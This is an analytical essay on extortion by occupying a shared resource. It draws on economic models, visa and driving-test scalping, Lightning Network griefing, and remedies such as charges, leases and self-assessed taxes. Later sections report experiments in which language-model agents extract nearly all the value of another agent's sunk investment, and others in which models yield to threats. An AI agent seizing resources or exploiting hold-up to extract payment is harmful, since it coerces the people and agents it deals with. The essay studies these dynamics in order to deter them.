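Teaching the program is more expensive, because at first the occupier would have to block nearly every trip. It can avoid much of this expense by starting with a reward, such as returning 25 for every 20 it receives and leaving the bridge open. Once the program ticks the box regularly, the occupier can phase out the reward and introduce blockades. A program that only compares average costs doesn't distinguish between earning a reward and avoiding a loss.

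The program's occasional experiments don't help it escape. Each isolated refusal costs it 10 more than paying, so it learns not to refuse. Ten refusals in a row might have driven the occupier away, but the program never refuses that many times in a row, and the benefit would arrive too late for the program to credit it to the first refusal. It also cannot learn that its habit of paying attracts occupiers.

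A person who found a robot on the bridge after every missed payment would probably suspect something and might refuse out of spite, but extortion can be much harder to spot. If the user only notices that the bridge is impassable whenever it hasn't paid, the payment could just as well be an honest maintenance fee for repairs the bridge really needs. Refusing every payment that seems to prevent some unexplained harm would also do the user harm, since agents learn many useful things by noticing that things go badly when they don't do something. An updateless user would ignore a stated threat, but this policy gains it nothing if it doesn't realise that there is a threat.

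### When one extorter has many victims

If each user crosses the bridge only once, it has little reason to bear the cost of a refusal, because only later users would benefit. Protection rackets, in which a gang collects regular payments from many shops and restaurants, exploit a similar problem. Elsenbroich, in *Simulating Extortees*, models a racket in which a business owner refuses to pay if

p × a × d < m

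Here p is the owner's estimate of the chance of punishment, a is a number between 0 and 1 that represents the owner's attitude to risk, d is the damage and m is the payment demanded. When the owner sees a punishment in the neighbourhood, p jumps to 1, then falls by 0.01 with each step in which the owner sees none.

The model sets the damage at 1 million and the demand at 50, so a typical owner keeps paying until p has dropped almost to zero, about 100 steps after the last punishment it saw. A single attack can therefore keep a whole neighbourhood paying for a long time. In the simulations, as in real rackets, most owners complied and the gang seldom had to punish anyone.

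Paying makes sense for each user, but together the users would lose less by refusing. Suppose ten users each depend on a different bridge, and one occupier demands 20 a day from each, although it can block only one bridge a day. If nine users pay, the tenth is sure to be blocked if it refuses, so it pays 20 to avoid losing 30. The occupier collects 200 a day. If all ten refused, it could block only one bridge, and their combined loss would be 30 a day.

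In this example, refusing is better than paying if two users refuse. Each would then have a 50% chance of a blockade, for an expected loss of 15, which is less than the 20 demanded. But neither wants to refuse first, and an occupier that could punish everybody would be harder to resist.

Elsenbroich also tries a rule under which owners think as a group. They multiply m by G, the number of owners in the group, and so compare one owner's expected punishment with what the whole group would pay. Early results suggest that groups must be large to make much difference. With the model's numbers, an owner with a = 0.5 who puts the chance of punishment at just 1% would refuse only in a group of more than 100. The rule includes the damage to only one owner, so it would make refusal look too attractive if the gang could punish several.

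### Threatening to make a false report

Victims could warn each other about an extorter, so that nobody deals with it again. But agents can also extort by threatening to make such reports. Barron and Guo (2019) show this in *The Use and Misuse of Coordinated Punishments*, using a model of a manager who employs a series of workers.

Suppose good work is worth 10 to the manager and costs the worker 5 in effort. Each worker does the job first and relies on the manager to pay 5 afterwards. If she doesn't, the worker tells all later workers, and nobody works for her again. She would lose a profit of 5 on every future worker, so she pays as long as her discount factor δ is at least 0.5.

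A worker could instead do nothing and threaten to report the manager unless she pays him 4.9. Later workers can't see whether he worked, so a false report would hurt her as much as a true one. She was willing to pay 5 to avoid a bad report, so she will pay 4.9. The worker is better off than if he had worked, and every other worker can do the same. Barron and Guo prove that when workers can make this threat, the only equilibrium is one in which nobody works and the manager pays nothing.

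The result assumes that workers can commit in advance to what they will report after each possible payment. This is a weaker assumption than commitment to a blockade, because a worker loses nothing by making a false report. Barron and Guo show that, even without this commitment, the same threats can be part of an equilibrium in which workers are willing to carry them out.

They cite several cases of this misuse. Early eBay sellers pressed buyers for positive reviews by threatening to leave negative ones for anyone who complained. An Illinois union official was convicted of extorting personal bribes from businesses by threatening labour unrest.

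A blacklist of robots that block bridges could suffer from the same problem. While an honest robot is halfway through a delivery, a user might threaten to report it as an occupier unless it pays 10. If being on the list would cost the robot more than 10, it would pay, so the list would have created a new way to extort money without occupying anything.

Investigations can reduce the threat by tying reports to what happened. In Barron and Guo's model, cooperation recovers completely if everybody can see how hard each worker worked. If the evidence is imperfect, a worker who shirks may get away with a false report. Workers can then still extract some extra pay, and the manager gains less from keeping her reputation. The workers may therefore prefer a flawed investigation to a perfect one.

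A continuing relationship between the manager and each worker also helps. If they will deal with each other again after the report, they can cooperate if she refused an extortionate demand and stop cooperating if she gave in to one. The manager then has a reason to refuse, and the worker has less to gain from threatening her.

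## Has it been observed in real systems and between AI agents?

Occupying a resource for payment is common in online booking systems, where resellers use software to take free or cheap appointments and sell them to the people who need them. Attackers can also lock up capacity in Bitcoin payment networks at little cost, though in the best-studied attacks they aim to do harm and don't demand money. In a 2026 experiment, language models took nearly all the value of another agent's investment once that agent could no longer undo it. But the experiment's rules gave them that power, so they didn't have to seize anything.

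### Appointments taken by bots

After the Syrian civil war began, German consulates in the Middle East noticed that visa interview slots disappeared almost as soon as they went online, and that many people with bookings never turned up. According to the American Economic Association's *Black market for appointments* (2021), resellers took the free slots and sold them to asylum seekers, sometimes for as much as $500. The German Foreign Office asked a group of economists for help, and *How to Avoid Black Markets for Appointments with Online Booking Systems* (Hakimov, Heller and colleagues, 2021) presents the resulting model, experiment and proposed remedy.

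The consulates checked identities, but this didn't stop the resellers, known as scalpers. A scalper's program books a slot under an invented name. When a client pays, the program cancels the booking and rebooks the slot in the client's name before anyone else can take it. The client is paying the scalper to release the slot and rebook it quickly. Hakimov and colleagues found similar markets for immigration appointments in Dublin and for hospital appointments in China, where scalpers charged up to 50 times the official price.

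In the model, an office offers a number of free slots, and each person who wants one values it at some private amount v. A scalper can enter the market at a cost c, which is the seizing cost. It names a price p, sees how many people buy, and then decides how many slots to book. Holding a slot costs nothing. The payment ceiling is v, because the model gives a person who doesn't get a slot no alternative.

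If the scalper enters, it books every slot, including those it can't sell. People who expect all the slots to be blocked will buy if v is above p. The scalper's threat to block unsold slots is weakly credible because booking them is free.

Hakimov and colleagues ran an experiment with 240 participants in Berlin, in groups of one scalper and five appointment seekers. Each round had four slots, and either three or all five seekers needed one. A slot was worth between 50 and 100 points to a seeker, and entering the market cost the scalper 150 points per round.

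With five active seekers, the scalper's best price is 60, at which it can expect to sell 3.67 slots and make a profit of 70. With three seekers, its best option is to sell three slots at 50 each, which only covers its entry cost.

The table shows the results once participants had some experience. In the "batch" system, the office collects requests for a while and then draws lots.

| Booking system | Active seekers | Scalpers who entered | Scalpers' average profit | Seekers' average payoff |
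|---|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 5 | 79% | 22.8 | 37 |
| First come, first served | 3 | 47% | −20.3 | 55 |
| Batch | 5 | 20.5% | −22.7 | 69 |
| Batch | 3 | 7.5% | −10 | 74 |

In rounds with five seekers, only four can get a slot, so Hakimov and colleagues divided the seekers' payoffs in those rounds by 0.8 to make the rows comparable.

Under first come, first served, scalpers who entered carried out the implicit threat by booking all four slots 92% of the time with five seekers and 87% of the time with three. Seekers were more likely to buy after a round in which the scalper had booked everything.

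Even so, scalpers facing five seekers made only about a third of the predicted profit. Seekers refused to buy in 24% of the cases where they would have gained by buying, giving up 16 points on average. Hakimov and colleagues suggest that seekers were trying to discourage high prices or keep the scalper out of later rounds. This partly worked. Scalpers lost about 27 points per round in the first five rounds with high demand, and some stopped entering after several losses in a row.

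Unlike the robot with no errand, the scalper can serve a purpose when there are more people than slots, because a price directs the slots to the people who value them most. In the five-seeker rounds, the people who got slots did value them more under first come, first served than under the batch system. But seekers as a group were worse off, because the scalper took much of the gain. An office that wants poor applicants to have the same chance as rich ones would also not count this sorting as a benefit.

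### Why batches remove the profit

In the batch system, the office collects requests for a fixed period, such as a day, and accepts only one per identity. If there are too many requests at the end of the period, a lottery decides who gets a slot. A cancelled slot goes into the next batch.

Suppose five people want four slots. Each has an 80% chance of getting one by applying directly. A scalper that submits a client's name can offer only the same 80%, so the client has no reason to pay. If the scalper adds ten invented names, everyone's chance, including its clients', falls to 4/15, or about 27%. The scalper may win slots under the invented names, but it can't transfer them to anyone.

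Both changes are necessary. If the scalper could still book faster than everyone else but couldn't change names, people would give it their names in advance. If it were no faster but could transfer slots, it would enter the lottery many times and sell the slots it won. Hagenbach and Kübler (2021), in *Allocation of online appointments*, point out that scalpers do this with lotteries for major sports events, where identity checks at the entrance are unreliable or impossible.

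Under the batch system, the scalper could still threaten to submit millions of invented names unless somebody buys. If one person pays, the scalper does best to submit only that person's name, and everyone else's chances recover too. Each seeker would therefore prefer that someone else pay, and in this equilibrium the scalper can expect only about one buyer. In an appendix, Hakimov and colleagues show that when there are more seekers than slots, the scalper's expected revenue can't exceed 55% of the highest value anyone places on a slot. In the experiment that would be 55 points, far less than the entry cost of 150.

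Some participants tried this anyway. Scalpers who entered the batch system with five active seekers submitted ten or more requests about 40% of the time. But seekers were no more likely to buy after a round in which the scalper had blocked the lottery. Scalpers entered 137 rounds under these conditions. They sold nothing in 68 of them and made a profit in only two, earning 15 points in each.

A small deposit that the scalper loses on each unused booking has a more mixed effect. In the batch system, it makes flooding costly, so the threat is no longer credible. Under first come, first served, it stops the scalper from blocking slots it can't sell. If there are enough slots for everyone, people then have no reason to buy from the scalper, and the black market disappears.

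But scalping can still be profitable despite a deposit when slots are scarce. In an example from Hakimov and colleagues, 20 people compete for 15 slots that they value at between 10 and 100, entry costs the scalper 100, and the deposit is 2. The scalper's best price is 28, which gives it an expected profit of 259. A person who values a slot at 36 has a 97% chance of getting one by buying, compared with 21% by applying directly, so buying is only just worthwhile. The deposit is also less effective if the scalper books before people decide whether to buy, because it has already paid the deposits by then.

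Hagenbach and Kübler suggest collecting requests in week-long batches at French prefectures, where foreigners need appointments to renew their residence permits. With batches, the office can also see how many people want a slot, which it can't see in a first-come system once all the slots are taken.

### Driving tests in Britain

Outside the laboratory, some learner drivers in Britain have paid resellers far more than the official fee for a driving test. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into car driving test waiting times* (2025) reports that the standard weekday fee is £62 and that some learners paid up to £500 in total for a slot. In a government call for evidence, 31% of the 21,656 people who answered a question about resellers had used one. The share among all learners may differ, because people with bad experiences may have been more likely to respond.

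The reseller books a slot using one learner's licence number. A buyer books any available test, however distant, and the reseller then swaps the two bookings. The number of swapped tests rose from 39,000 in 2019 to 327,000 in 2024. Not all of these swaps were resales, because driving instructors also swapped tests to send the pupil who was most ready.

To take a driving test slot, a reseller has to pay the fee and have access to the booking system. Lancefield (2026), in *New driving test booking rules come into force*, cites a BBC investigation that found touts offering instructors up to £250 a month for their login details. Holding the slot costs very little, because *More driving test changes* (Jervis) explains that the fee is refundable with ten working days' notice. A reseller can look for a buyer for months and cancel if none appears. One sale at £500 leaves £438 after the £62 fee, which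 is more than a month's payment for a login. But £500 is the top of the reported range, so a typical sale may bring in much less.

The most a learner would pay depends on how much they would lose by waiting. The reported wait was 22 weeks in September 2025, up from about five before the pandemic. Around 30% of learners surveyed needed a licence for a current or future job, and some of them could lose far more than £500 by waiting.

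Resellers didn't create the original shortage. The testing agency estimates that the pandemic prevented 1.1 million tests, and demand then grew for other reasons. Learners also made the problem worse by booking before they were ready, or in places where they didn't intend to take the test. The agency can't tell which bookings come from bots, so nobody knows how much resellers add to the wait. They do profit from it, because learners will pay to avoid a long wait.

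Technical defences had limited success. Bot developers got round one important measure within a day. The government then changed the rules in 2026. In March it cut the number of changes allowed to a booking from six to two, in May it banned anyone but the learner from booking a test, and in June it limited moves to the three nearest test centres. Jervis reports that websites selling swaps appeared on the day the March rules took effect.

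By October 2026, waits for driving tests had fallen below 20 weeks, according to Jervis's *Driving test wait times finally dip below 20 weeks*. But examiners had conducted about 2.16 million tests over the previous year, up from 1.84 million in 2024–25. The extra tests could explain the improvement even if the new rules had no effect on resellers.

### Speculators in auctions

Scalpers profit because the official price stays at zero or £62 however many people want a slot. An auction lets the price rise with demand, which could remove the profit from reselling. *Speculation in Standard Auctions with Resale* (Rod Garratt and Thomas Tröger, 2006) examines this using a speculator who everyone knows has no use for the item.

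The answer depends on the type of auction. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose a city auctions the right to control the bridge for a day, and the only bidders are a speculator and one user, who values the right at anywhere between 0 and 60. In one equilibrium, the user bids its true value and the speculator bids nothing. If the speculator outbid the user, it would pay the user's full value and couldn't resell the right for more.

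In another equilibrium, the speculator bids 60 and the user bids nothing, so the speculator wins and pays nothing. It then offers the bridge to the user for 30. The user accepts half the time, so the speculator makes 15 on average. The user can't do better by outbidding the speculator, because it would have to pay 60. The speculator's seizing cost is zero despite the city's auction, because the user expects to lose and doesn't compete.

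Garratt and Tröger show that a range of such equilibria exists in second-price auctions and in English auctions, where the price rises until one bidder is left. In a first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid, the speculator may win but makes no profit. A city that wanted to keep speculators away from the bridge would therefore do better with a first-price auction.

These are theoretical results about what could happen, and they depend on bidders who can foresee the resale.

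Speculation also differs from parking on an open bridge because the speculator buys a recognised right. If several speculators compete to buy it, the seller receives some of the profit they hope to make, whereas agents racing to an unowned bridge only waste fuel.

### Locked capacity in the Lightning Network

The Lightning Network is a system for making Bitcoin payments without recording each one on the blockchain. Two people set aside coins in a shared "channel" and pay each other from it as often as they like. If Alice has no channel with Bob, she can send her payment along a chain of channels, through Dave and then Charlie, who each charge a small fee.

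To make this safe, Bob chooses a secret number. Charlie promises to pay Bob if he reveals the number before a deadline. Dave makes the same promise to Charlie, and Alice makes it to Dave, each with a later deadline. While they wait, Charlie, Dave and Alice have to set aside the coins they promised.

If Bob says nothing, the coins stay locked until the deadline. This is called a griefing attack. In *Strategic Analysis of Griefing Attack in Lightning Network*, Mazumdar, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) analyse an attacker who pays other members of the network to carry it out. A bribed member sends a payment to itself along the longest permitted route and then doesn't respond. A payment of 100 coins over ten channels locks 100 of the member's own coins and 900 of other people's.

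The occupied resource here is the capacity to forward payments. The seizing cost is the cost of routing the payment and opening any new channels. The holding cost is the fees that the attacker's own coins could have earned in the meantime. The attacker's bribe covers these costs and supplies the coins for the payment. It also includes about twice the lost fees, which leaves the bribed member better off than if it had behaved honestly.

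Each victim would pay at most roughly the fees it expects to lose before the deadline, but nobody asks the victims for money in this model, where the attacker spends a budget to disrupt the network. Mazumdar and colleagues also cite work in which griefing eliminates particular channels. This could benefit a rival, because payments that can't use one member's channel may take another route, where someone else collects the fees. A rival attacking for this reason wants the channel to stay blocked, so it would charge much more to release it than an occupier that has no use for the blockage.

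An attacker could try to sell the release instead. If each of the nine other channels lost fees of 1, the victims together would pay up to 9, while the attacker would lose only 1 in fees on its own coins, plus the cost of setting up the attack. But one release frees every channel on the route, so each victim would rather let another pay. The amount at stake also shrinks as the deadline approaches. Since members of the network can see only their immediate neighbours on a route, most victims wouldn't know whether the person demanding money was the one holding up the payment.

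An earlier proposal would fine the recipient, Bob, for staying silent past the deadline and compensate the others from a deposit he had put down. Mazumdar and colleagues find that Bob can avoid the fine by cancelling just before the deadline, after locking everybody's coins for almost the whole period. They conjecture that Bitcoin's current scripting system doesn't allow an efficient way to punish this.

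The fine still makes the attack somewhat more expensive, because the attacker has to lock up the deposit too. For example, if a payment of 100 required a deposit of 50, an attacker with 3,000 coins could run 20 attacks at once instead of 30.

To raise the cost further, Mazumdar and colleagues add a guaranteed minimum compensation and shorten the longest permitted route. In their simulations on copies of the network, a minimum of 2.5% of the payment, with routes of up to ten channels, reduced total locked coins to 28%, compared with at least 40% under the original fine. These changes limit how much an attacker can block but don't stop the attacks.

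### Language models and a sunk investment

Bots book driving tests and lock up channels because people decide to use them that way. The closest evidence on whether AI agents would do something similar on their own initiative comes from *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, October 2026), in which two leading language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, played a hold-up game.

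A seller can spend $8,000 to adapt a product for one buyer, which raises the product's value to that buyer from $10,000 to $22,000. Nobody else has any use for the adapted product. Once the seller has spent the money, the buyer can offer $1,000. The seller then loses $7,000 if it accepts and $8,000 if it refuses, so it accepts. A seller that foresees this doesn't adapt the product, although adapting it would create a net gain of $4,000.

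The models played under five sets of rules, four of which Hoppe and Schmitz had tested on people in 2011. The table shows how often both sides took part and the seller adapted the product.

| Contract | What happens after the seller's decision | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The buyer offers a price | 41.5% | 0% |
| Reference price | The same, but the rules mention $15,000 as a common price | – | 0% |
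| Fixed price | The sale goes ahead at $15,000 | 23.4% | 0% |
| Option | The buyer can buy at $15,000, or there is no sale | 90.9% | 100% |
| Renegotiable option | The buyer can buy at $15,000 or offer another price | 67.2% | 0% |

The ordinary option protects the seller because the buyer will pay $15,000 for an adapted product worth $22,000, but not for an unadapted one worth $10,000. The seller therefore adapts the product and makes $7,000. If the buyer can renegotiate, it can ignore the option and offer $1,000, so the seller loses that protection. The fixed price fails because the seller gets $15,000 whether or not it adapts the product. The seller wouldn't adapt it, so the buyer refuses to sign.

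Yao and colleagues ran 1,440 games covering 96 business scenarios, five contracts and three pairings of the models. The sellers adapted the product in all 288 games with the ordinary option and in none of the other 1,152. Unlike the models, people had invested much more often under the renegotiable option than without a contract, perhaps because they treated the agreed price as a standard of fairness.

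No seller adapted the product when the buyer could set the price, so these games couldn't show how a buyer would treat a seller that had. Yao and colleagues tested this separately by telling buyers that the seller had already adapted it. No buyer offered more than $1,000, even when the adapted product was worth $66,000. The finding that these models take nearly the whole value of a sunk investment therefore comes from this test, not the 1,440 games.

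The researchers had told the models to maximise profit, but this instruction does not seem to explain the result. In a further 1,152 games, half with the instruction and half without it, the sellers' decisions to adapt were the same.

Another possibility is that the models recognised a textbook problem and repeated the textbook answer. To check this, Yao and colleagues changed the numbers so that the buyer would use the option even if the seller did nothing. Adapting the product would then only cost the seller money, and none of the 48 sellers in these games adapted it. This rules out a simple rule such as "invest whenever the option price covers the cost", but it doesn't show how the models reached their decisions.

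Smaller models used a strong position less effectively. In a separate game, a model chose how much to invest before buying from a pricing program. Opus and Sol made the most profitable investment in all 768 of their decisions, investing only when they could set the price. When GPT-5.6 Luna could set the price, it gave up $88,900 on average out of an attainable $137,000, mostly by offering the program far more than necessary. Explaining how the program would respond reduced the loss to $37,200. The split of a payment may therefore depend partly on which model is bargaining, even when the rules give one side all the power.

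### What this means for a bridge

The seller in the hold-up game is like a user that has already driven to the foot of the bridge, and the buyer is like the occupier, which can now charge more. The results suggest that capable models would fully exploit such an advantage, and that a non-binding sense of fairness wouldn't restrain them.

But the buyer didn't create its advantage or spend money to block anything, and it didn't have to choose between leaving and staying after a refusal. Unlike the robot with no errand, it also had a real use for the product. So the experiment doesn't show that language models would seize a resource to be paid for releasing it.

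If the models reasoned in the same way on the bridge, they might be hard to extort with an empty threat. A model in the user's place would infer that the parked robot prefers to leave and would refuse to pay. But if the robot had put down a deposit that made staying worthwhile, the same model might pay 29 to avoid losing 30. The appointment seekers in Berlin often refused much better offers. Sellers in the hold-up game accepted prices at or near zero, but this is only indirect evidence, since they had spent nothing and had nothing to lose.

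The models also played each hold-up game only once, with the payoffs stated in the rules, and repeated play could change the result. GPT-6.1 Sol took part in every game between two models, so pairings without it, such as two copies of Opus, might behave differently.

Other experiments test different parts of the problem. In Garcia Segura and colleagues' game of chicken, the model that learned to go straight was claiming something like a bridge, but it took the right of way for its own use and couldn't sell it. Oesterheld and colleagues' work on surrogate goals tests how language models respond to threats, which is the position of whoever needs to use the bridge.

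Studies of overuse, such as the GovSim fishing tests, also don't show whether AI agents would occupy a shared resource to be paid for leaving it. A model can empty a lake of fish without threatening anyone or offering to stop for money, and one that fishes with restraint might still block a bridge until it is paid to move.

In none of these experiments could an agent with no use for a resource seize it and charge another agent for its release. A direct test could use the numbers from the bridge example. Researchers would tell one model that it has no deliveries to make, that driving to the bridge costs 5 and that each period on it costs 2. A second model would have a parcel to deliver, and the two could send each other messages and money. The researchers would record whether the idle model goes to the bridge without anyone suggesting it, and whether it stays there after the other model refuses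 to pay.

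## What prevents occupation for payment?

A remedy for occupation has to raise what the occupier spends or lower what it can expect to be paid. A city could make it expensive to sit on the bridge, build a second bridge, or take away the occupier's right to set its own price. A robot that needs to cross could also refuse to pay. All of these remedies have drawbacks, and much of the burden falls on robots that are only trying to cross.

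### Charging for time

Suppose the city charges 7 for each period a robot is on the bridge. An occupier that waits three periods for a user now spends 5 + 3 × (2 + 7) = 32 instead of 11. This exceeds the ceiling of 30, so the robot does not occupy the bridge. The charge also weakens its threat, since staying for three periods after a refusal would cost it 27 instead of 6.

Honest users pay the charge too. If crossing takes one period, it now costs them 17 instead of 10. The detour is then only 23 worse than the bridge, which lowers the ceiling, so a smaller charge would be enough.

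| Charge per period | Cost of an honest crossing | Ceiling | Cost to an occupier that waits three periods | Cost to an occupier that waits one period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 30 | 11 | 7 |
| 5 | 15 | 25 | 26 | 12 |
| 7 | 17 | 23 | 32 | 14 |
| 12 | 22 | 18 | 47 | 19 |

An occupier that knows the user's timetable needs to hold the bridge for only one period. Deterring it requires a charge of 12, which more than doubles the cost of an honest crossing.

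The city can hand the money back in equal shares, so the charge itself isn't wasted. But a robot whose detour costs only 6 more than the bridge will now take the detour to avoid paying 7, even when nobody else wants to cross. The city could instead make the first period free and charge 10 for each later one. A robot that crosses promptly would pay nothing, and an occupier that waits three periods would spend 31. This wouldn't stop the occupier that knows the timetable, and it would also charge a robot that breaks down halfway for each period it is stuck there after the first.

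The charge also has to build up over time. Otherwise an occupier could leave just before it fell due, as attackers could under the fine proposed for the Lightning Network.

### Leases and quotas

A lease limits how long an agent can hold a resource instead of putting a price on it. *LAP* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol for AI agents to book laboratory instruments. An agent that needs an instrument to itself requests an exclusive lease with an expiry time. If it doesn't renew the lease before then, the instrument becomes free, so a crashed program can't block it forever. Another agent that requests the instrument in the meantime gets an error message with the holder's name and the expiry time, and can queue or try later.

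Zhu and colleagues list "reservation hoarding" among the threats to their system and rely on expiry, quotas, and a rule that lets urgent jobs displace current ones to contain it. Expiry alone would do little, because an occupier can keep renewing. The protocol also has an optional spending cap, but it counts only the cost of the tasks an agent runs, so an agent that leaves the instrument idle never reaches it. Each laboratory can choose whether to adopt the remaining measures, quotas and the displacement rule. The protocol has not yet been implemented, so there is no evidence of how well any of these measures work.

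A firm limit on renewals would also lower the most a user would pay, because the user could wait instead. Suppose no robot may hold the bridge for more than three periods and the user is next in the queue. A user that loses 1 per period of waiting would lose at most 3 by refusing to pay, so it would pay no more than 3. A user that loses 10 per period would still pay up to 30.

The limit hurts honest agents with long jobs. An agent that needs four uninterrupted periods gains nothing from three, and in a laboratory an interruption could ruin an irreplaceable sample.

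*Courtesy as a Means to Coordinate* (Danassis and Faltings, 2019) combines quotas with an access fee. In one example, many wireless devices compete for a few transmission slots, and devices that choose the same slot collide and incur a loss. A device could "bully" the others by using one slot until they all give up. Under the proposed convention, each device involved in a collision backs off with a fixed probability. A device without a slot checks one at random and claims it if it is free. The devices take turns according to a shared repeating signal, such as the time of day, and monitors stop any device from taking more than one turn per cycle.

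The monitors can count turns with artificial cash. Suppose each device starts with 100 and a turn costs 100. After a successful turn, the monitor returns 99, so the device can't afford another until the next cycle, when the fee drops to 99. A device that saved its cash would have to sit out 69 cycles before it could afford two turns at once, and the monitors can replace the currency before then. Honest devices lose nothing of real value by paying the fee. But the cash can't physically stop a device from transmitting, so the system still needs to punish devices that transmit without paying, such as by refusing to relay their data.

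Danassis and Faltings prove that agents that are patient enough can gain almost nothing by abandoning the convention. In simulations with 16 agents and four resources, agents following the convention earned 15.7 on average, while agents using standard learning algorithms earned −81 or less. When each check for a free resource carried the same penalty as a collision, the average fell from 15.7 to −22.4. Neither figure subtracts anything for running the monitors.

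A bully in this model wants the slot for its own use, and nobody can pay it to leave. The quota would restrict an agent that occupies the slot for payment in the same way, if the monitors can tell agents apart. An occupier with 20 identities would have 20 quotas, which is why the batch system for consulate appointments depends on checking names.

### Better alternatives for the user

The legal scholar Lee Anne Fennell points out in *Property Attachments* that owning something unique gives real leverage only if the owner can refuse any offer and the buyer has no good substitute. On the bridge, a detour that costs less than 21 is a good enough substitute to deter the occupier.

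A single user who spends 15 per trip to keep a shorter detour open wastes more than the occupier would. If ten users share that upkeep, each pays only 1.5, so spare capacity makes more sense for a city or a data centre than for a single user.

Spare capacity protects against occupation only while it stays unused. Ten interchangeable servers offer little protection if honest jobs fill nine of them, because an occupier then needs to seize only one. An operator that wants every server busy will therefore tend to remove the protection without noticing.

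A designer can also reduce the most an agent will pay, without building anything, by telling it when to give up. With the long road flooded, the goal-directed robot with a budget of 300 would pay up to 290 to cross. If its owner tells it to abandon any delivery that costs more than 100, it will pay at most 90. The instruction makes no difference when the usual detour is open. However, the robot may abandon a parcel that was worth more than its owner realised.

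### Replacing the veto with a price

A rule can also remove the occupier's power to refuse any offer. *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) distinguishes three ways the law can protect a right. Under a property rule, anyone who wants the right must buy it at a price the holder accepts. Under a liability rule, anyone may take it by paying a value that a court or another official body sets. If the right is inalienable, the holder can't sell it even to a willing buyer.

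"Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability" illustrates the case for a liability rule with an imaginary tract of land called Guidacres, which 1,000 people own in equal parcels. Each owner values a parcel at $8,000, or $8 million in total. The 100,000 people of a nearby town would pay $100 each to turn the tract into a park, or $10 million in total. A sale could benefit everybody, but it fails if enough owners demand more than $10,000 to get a larger share of the $2 million gain. Under a liability rule, the town can take the land at an officially set value, so owners gain nothing by holding out.

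Suppose the city applies this rule to the bridge, letting any user clear it by paying 8 to whoever is on it. An occupier that waited three periods would lose 3, so it stays away. A robot that loses 8 by backing off halfway through its delivery comes out even, but one that loses 25 by moving ends up 17 worse off. If clearing the bridge is worth only 20 to the user, forcing that robot to move also destroys value. A price of 25 would compensate it fully but give an occupier a profit of 14. Unless the city can tell which robots have an errand, it can't set a single price that both protects the delivery robot with the larger loss and deters the occupier.

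Calabresi and Melamed see the same difficulty with land. An owner who asks for $12,000 when the neighbours have sold identical plots for $10,000 may be holding out or may be attached to the place. Official valuation ignores such attachment, so it sometimes sets the price too low. They still favour it where negotiating the price would cost more.

Making a place on the bridge inalienable would mean banning all payments for leaving it. If the city could enforce the ban, it would stop agents from occupying the bridge to be paid for leaving, but it would also rule out paying the robot 8 to back off and save the user 30.

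### Letting the owner declare the price

A self-assessed tax needs no official valuation. *Property Is Only Another Name for Monopoly* (Posner and Weyl, 2017) develops a version of the tax that the economist Arnold Harberger had proposed for raising revenue. Owners declare a price for each thing they own, pay tax on that price, and must sell to anyone who offers it.

Suppose an owner values a machine at 100, and each year there is a 30% chance that somebody who values it more will turn up. The tax is also 30% of the price she declares. If she declares 110 instead of 100, she expects to gain 0.3 × 10 = 3 from a higher sale price but pays 3 more in tax. If she declares 90, she saves tax but may have to sell the machine for less than it is worth to her. So she has no reason to declare anything but 100.

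The tax also discourages her from improving what she owns. Posner and Weyl describe an owner who could spend $75,000 to raise the value of an asset from $100,000 to $200,000. At a tax of 30%, she would pay $30,000 more in tax and keep only $70,000 of the increase, so she wouldn't invest. At 10%, she would keep $90,000 and go ahead, though she would then have a reason to declare too high a price. They suggest a compromise of 5% to 10% a year for most assets.

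An annual rate like that would barely affect a robot that parks for an hour. But occupiers don't improve a bridge, so the city can set a much higher rate there. Suppose a user arrives in one period out of three on average, and the tax per period is a third of the declared price. An occupier that wants 30 must declare 30 and pay 10 per period. It waits three periods on average, so its expected tax equals the 30 it receives, and it loses its other costs of 11. Declaring a different price doesn't help, because the tax changes in proportion.

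An occupier that knows when the user will arrive pays the tax only once. It spends 10 + 7 = 17 and makes 13. Honest robots also pay the tax. One that would lose 25 by moving has to declare 25 and pay about 8 for a single crossing.

The tax would also help a user that needs several parts. A developer could add up the declared prices of all the plots on a route and buy every plot at once, so no owner could gain by waiting to sell last.

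Fennell objects that a declared price doesn't protect everything an owner values. In her example, five friends own neighboring houses, and one of them values his at $400,000 with his friends nearby but only $100,000 without them. If a developer buys the other four houses, he loses $300,000 and receives nothing, although he may have paid tax for years on the higher value. A program could suffer the same kind of loss if its server were useful only because a partner program ran on the next one.

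Her other example is a mother who wants to stay in her house until her youngest child, now five, finishes school. The house is worth far more to her if she can stay the whole time, but under the tax she can't require a buyer to take all those years or none. A buyer could force her out halfway, after she had paid tax on a plan she couldn't complete. Posner and Weyl suggest letting owners set a waiting period between when a buyer reserves the property and when the buyer takes possession. They have in mind a limit of a year or two, which wouldn't help her much. They also doubt that strong attachments to property are common, and expect them to become rarer as people own less.

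Fennell had earlier argued that the owner's veto makes full ownership of land outdated in cities, and *In Defense of the Fee Simple* (2025) treats her as a leading critic of that form of ownership. She nonetheless objects that the tax would remove the veto without replacing everything it protects.

### Refusing to pay

A user's commitment never to pay deters occupiers only if they learn of it before they bind themselves to stay. To deter them, the user must therefore publish it and make it believable, for example with a deposit in a smart contract.

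A policy of refusing to pay can be worthwhile even if some occupiers ignore it. Suppose the user would otherwise meet an occupier on every trip and pay it 20, which leaves the user with 70. If the user refuses, and a share x of the occupiers come and stay regardless, it gets 90 − 30x on average. Refusing is better if x is below two thirds. If the occupiers would have asked for only 10, x has to be below one third. These thresholds depend on the user losing only 30 when an occupier stays. A hostage's family might not accept even a small chance that the kidnapper ignores its policy.

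A single user's refusal does little if occupiers can't tell users apart. At a payment of 30 and a cost of 11, occupation is profitable when at least 37% of users pay. If 60% refuse, the occupiers keep coming and those who refuse take the detour. If 65% refuse, the occupiers stop coming, which also benefits the users who would have paid, though they risked nothing.

Language models don't reliably follow either policy by default. In preliminary tests by Oesterheld and colleagues, some models seemed inclined never to give in to threats. Others, including strong models, often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to harmful ones. An occupier could test how a public model responds to threats before deciding whether to threaten an agent that runs on it.

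### Telling extortion from trade

A user that never pays also misses good deals. If a robot halfway through its own delivery would back off for 8, the user is 22 worse off for refusing. The user would like to refuse only the robots that came to be paid, but it can't tell which those are, because a robot that came to be paid can carry an empty box and appear to be making a delivery.

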